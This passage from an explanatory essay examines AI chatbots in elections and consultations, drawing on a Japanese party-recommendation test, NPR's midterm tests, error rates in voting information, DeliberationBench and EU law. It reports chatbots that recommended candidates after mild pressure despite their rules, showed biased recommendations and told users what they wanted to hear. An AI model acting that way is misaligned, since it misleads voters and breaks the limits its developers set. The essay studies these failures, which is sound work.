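| Stop taxing food | −7.3 | +5.8 |

The last two rows show that the paper's title is too broad, since stating left-wing views on foreign workers and the sales tax hardly increased the models' recommendations of the Communists. When voters stated no policy view, the models showed no consistent left-wing bias, though they recommended Team Mirai less than its election result would suggest.

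Miyazaki and Hall think the main cause is which sources the models can read. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper, *Akahata*, open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them. In 42% of its responses, GPT-5 Mini cited party websites more than any other kind of source. Their explanation is plausible, but the citations alone do not establish it. The two versions of xAI's Grok cited national newspapers most often, yet they recommended the Communists even more consistently than GPT-5 Mini on the first three issues in the table.

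The test also gave the models an unusually crude task, since real voters care about several issues and can ask follow-up questions. Miyazaki and Hall did not measure whether anyone's vote changed. But the problem also occurs outside Japan. Tech Policy Press reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice in the 2025 parliamentary election, because popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often.

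Chatbots can also agree with users too readily. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* describes a voter who suspected that his chatbot was only telling him what he wanted to hear, so he asked it to answer as a neutral third party. He then went to hear the party leaders speak in person.

### Voting information in the 2026 midterms

American chatbots are supposed to avoid recommending candidates, but NPR found that most would do so under mild pressure. In the test, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative within two or three messages. None gave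 a list to the independent.

OpenAI objected that the test was designed to get a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair. Matching a voter who cares about abortion rights with candidates who share her view may also be good advice. But the chatbots, oddly, helped the two voters who could most easily have guessed which party suited them and did not help the one who would have struggled to guess.

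The same NPR story covered a larger test of basic voting information, run by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead voters and make them miss a deadline, for example. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer interface with the public website and found similar answers.

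Other tests give very different figures. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February. However, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A study by Forum AI found at least one error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The researchers put different questions to different chatbots, so these results do not show whether accuracy is rising or falling.

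Mistakes like these can damage elicitation as badly as persuasion can. A voter who misses the registration deadline cannot vote, and one who never hears of a candidate cannot choose her. According to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI connected ChatGPT in October to information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. This is a sensible way to handle deadlines and polling places, because officials can give the right answer to those questions, though not to the question of which party a voter should prefer.

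### Ways of keeping them apart

Different organisations could do the asking and the campaigning. In the bus town, a university could interview residents and give the council only the totals, while the two campaigns ran their own chatbots. The university would have no reason to steer anyone, and a campaign could not use what the pensioner told the university about fares in its next message to her. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms could use people's answers in this way. The campaigns in the bus town could still use the published totals to choose their general message.

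Separate organisations may also share faults. The university and the company behind plan B might both use Claude. Using different models might not solve the problem, because models from three companies had similar biases in the Japanese test. This kind of separation suits a council better than a party, since people who make suggestions to Team Mirai presumably want them to reach the politicians who write its manifesto.

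Publishing the interviewer's instructions and questions lets outsiders look for loaded wording. People know about Team Mirai's blocked words, for example, only because the party released its code. But outsiders could not learn from the code how Anthropic had trained Claude. They also have to trust that the published version is the one in use. Wichers adds that being able to inspect a system's choices is different from being able to challenge them. If residents find that the council's interviewer never asks about the night bus, they need some way to get the question added.

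Telling people what a system is for is the easiest measure. A useful notice would state who runs the chatbot, whether they favour an outcome and who will see the answers, not just that the resident is talking to an AI. A resident who reads it can decline to take part or keep some things to herself, but the autocomplete experiments suggest that it may do little to protect her from influence if she carries on. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) makes the related point that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works and still undermine deliberation.

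A council can test for steering by randomly assigning residents to interviewers with different wording. One version might ask about fares first and the other about waiting times. A large difference between the two groups' answers must then come from the interviewers. Suppose 60% of residents prefer plan A, and each version interviews 500 of them:

| | Prefer plan A, first version | Prefer plan A, second version | Difference |
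|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version steers | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Only the first steers towards plan B | 48% | 60% | 12 |
| Both steer towards plan B | 48% | 48% | 0 |

With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about six points, so the council would notice the 12-point gap. It would not notice the error in the last row, where both versions mislead it by the same amount. To detect that error, it would need another group that answers a plain questionnaire without talking to an AI, as in the four-group experiment. The council is especially likely to need this group if both versions run on the same LLM.

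Independent auditors can send a chatbot thousands of scripted questions and compare the answers, which residents cannot do. Miyazaki and Hall did this with invented voters, at no risk to real ones. An audit's main weakness is that the system can change the next day. In early February 2026, in the middle of States United's study, Google's AI search began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its written answers mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards, none of its link-only responses did. Auditors would therefore need to repeat their questions until voting ends, not just ask them before the election campaign.

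Scripted questions also miss what happens in long private conversations. Auditors could read a sample of real conversations with users' consent, but the users who agree may not be typical. When a conversation changed someone's mind, auditors would still have to judge whether the change was good.

### DeliberationBench

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a way to make that judgement without deciding which political views are correct. They compare how an LLM changes people's opinions with how deliberative polls changed opinions on the same questions. If an LLM moves people in much the same directions as balanced deliberation did, Hewitt and colleagues take this as some evidence that its influence is legitimate.

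They used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and ran the experiment in four steps:

1. Each participant rated a set of proposals on one topic from 0 to 10.
2. Chance assigned the participant to one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.
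3. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic with the LLM, and the rest talked with it about travel. The researchers did not tell the LLMs to persuade anyone.
4. Participants rated the proposals again, and the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said they had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is probably the usual inconsistency in people's answers.

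Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in the conversations too, and this relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions. The researchers found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic caused the relationship. But the travel group was only a third as large, so a weak relationship would have been harder to detect there.

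The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not shrink after the conversations with LLMs. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after these conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that LLMs may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but did not test this.

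The six LLMs had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some of them much more than others. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that one company's chatbot will pull voters in its own direction. But because the effects were so similar, a council that only compared the interviewers with one another might have concluded that none of them moved opinions, when all six did.

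A correlation is also a forgiving test. Suppose a deliberative poll and two LLMs change average support for three proposals in the bus town as follows:

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | First LLM | Second LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fares | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Later buses | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| A new bus lane | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Both LLMs have a correlation of 1 with the poll because the changes they produce have the same order and spacing as the poll's. But the second LLM adds two points to every change, so it increases residents' support for a bus lane that they turned against when they deliberated. An LLM that moved people in the right directions but five times as far would also have a correlation of 1. Anyone who uses the benchmark as a safeguard should therefore also check the size and sign of each change.

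Hewitt and colleagues list other limits. Somebody chooses the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, so the benchmark is not free of bias. Old polls go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. All the data are American. An LLM might also give people better information than the original poll did, and it would then score badly for improving their views. The researchers warn developers against training models to match the benchmark, since similar changes in opinion can come from very different kinds of influence.

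### What European law covers

The European Union regulates some of this through its AI Act and a separate regulation on political advertising. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that harm people by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty.

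A chatbot that deliberately lied to the pensioner about fares might meet most of these conditions, but a court would still have to decide whether voting for the wrong bus plan counts as significant harm. Honest persuasion falls outside the ban, and so would most of the accidental bias that Miyazaki and Hall found.

The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote. It exempts tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A rule requiring chatbots to make clear that they are AI was also due to start in August 2026.

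This classification depends on what a system is intended to do, which works well when the system has a single purpose. It covers a campaign's chatbot but probably not a neutral survey interviewer. A general chatbot that recommends a party when a voter asks is harder to classify. It can influence a vote as much as a campaign's chatbot can, but its maker can say it was never intended to.

The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closer to separating listening from persuading. Political advertisements must carry a label and show who paid for them. Online, advertisers may use personal data to target people only if they collected it from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, including political opinions.

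Suppose a European party's chatbot asks the pensioner about the buses, and she says that fares worry her. The party could not simply add her answer to a file and use it to target her with advertisements. It is less clear whether the rule would stop the chatbot from adapting its next reply to her answer. The regulation also does not stop the party from using everyone's answers together to write one advertisement for the whole town. An independent chatbot's unpaid recommendation would not normally count as political advertising.

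### When officials have no reason to respond

The political scientist Daniel Berliner raises an objection that would remain even if all these safeguards worked. He argues that better listening achieves little where officials have no reason to respond to what they hear. On this view, governments ignore citizens mainly because of who holds power and what those people want, and a more accurate summary of public opinion wouldn't change that.

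Wichers gives two relevant examples. After the Yellow Vest protests, France held a "Great National Debate" in 2019, with about 10,000 town-hall meetings and 1.9 million online contributions in two months. Wichers concludes that hearing more people did not mean hearing them better. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had just 99 members, but its work on abortion led to a referendum in which about 66% of voters approved the change. Its advantage over the French debate was that its recommendation had a route to a binding decision.

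The best reply is that listening can give politicians a reason to respond when they have to compete. Japan's major parties had little incentive to speak for people who opposed the tax cut until Team Mirai showed that doing so could win votes. Ignoring citizens is also riskier if every party can see what they have asked for, because a rival may respond to them.

This reply depends on the electoral system. Team Mirai won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote because Japan fills part of its lower house by proportional representation. A party with 7% spread evenly across single-seat districts would usually win no seats, and its rivals could keep ignoring its voters. An unelected agency faces even less competition. Berliner's objection therefore applies most strongly to consultations that officials run themselves and can quietly shelve.

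Officials can make that harder by committing themselves before they know the answers. The bus town's council could promise to hold a vote on any plan that most residents in a random sample prefer to its own. The promise would also give the company behind plan B more reason to manipulate the residents in the sample.
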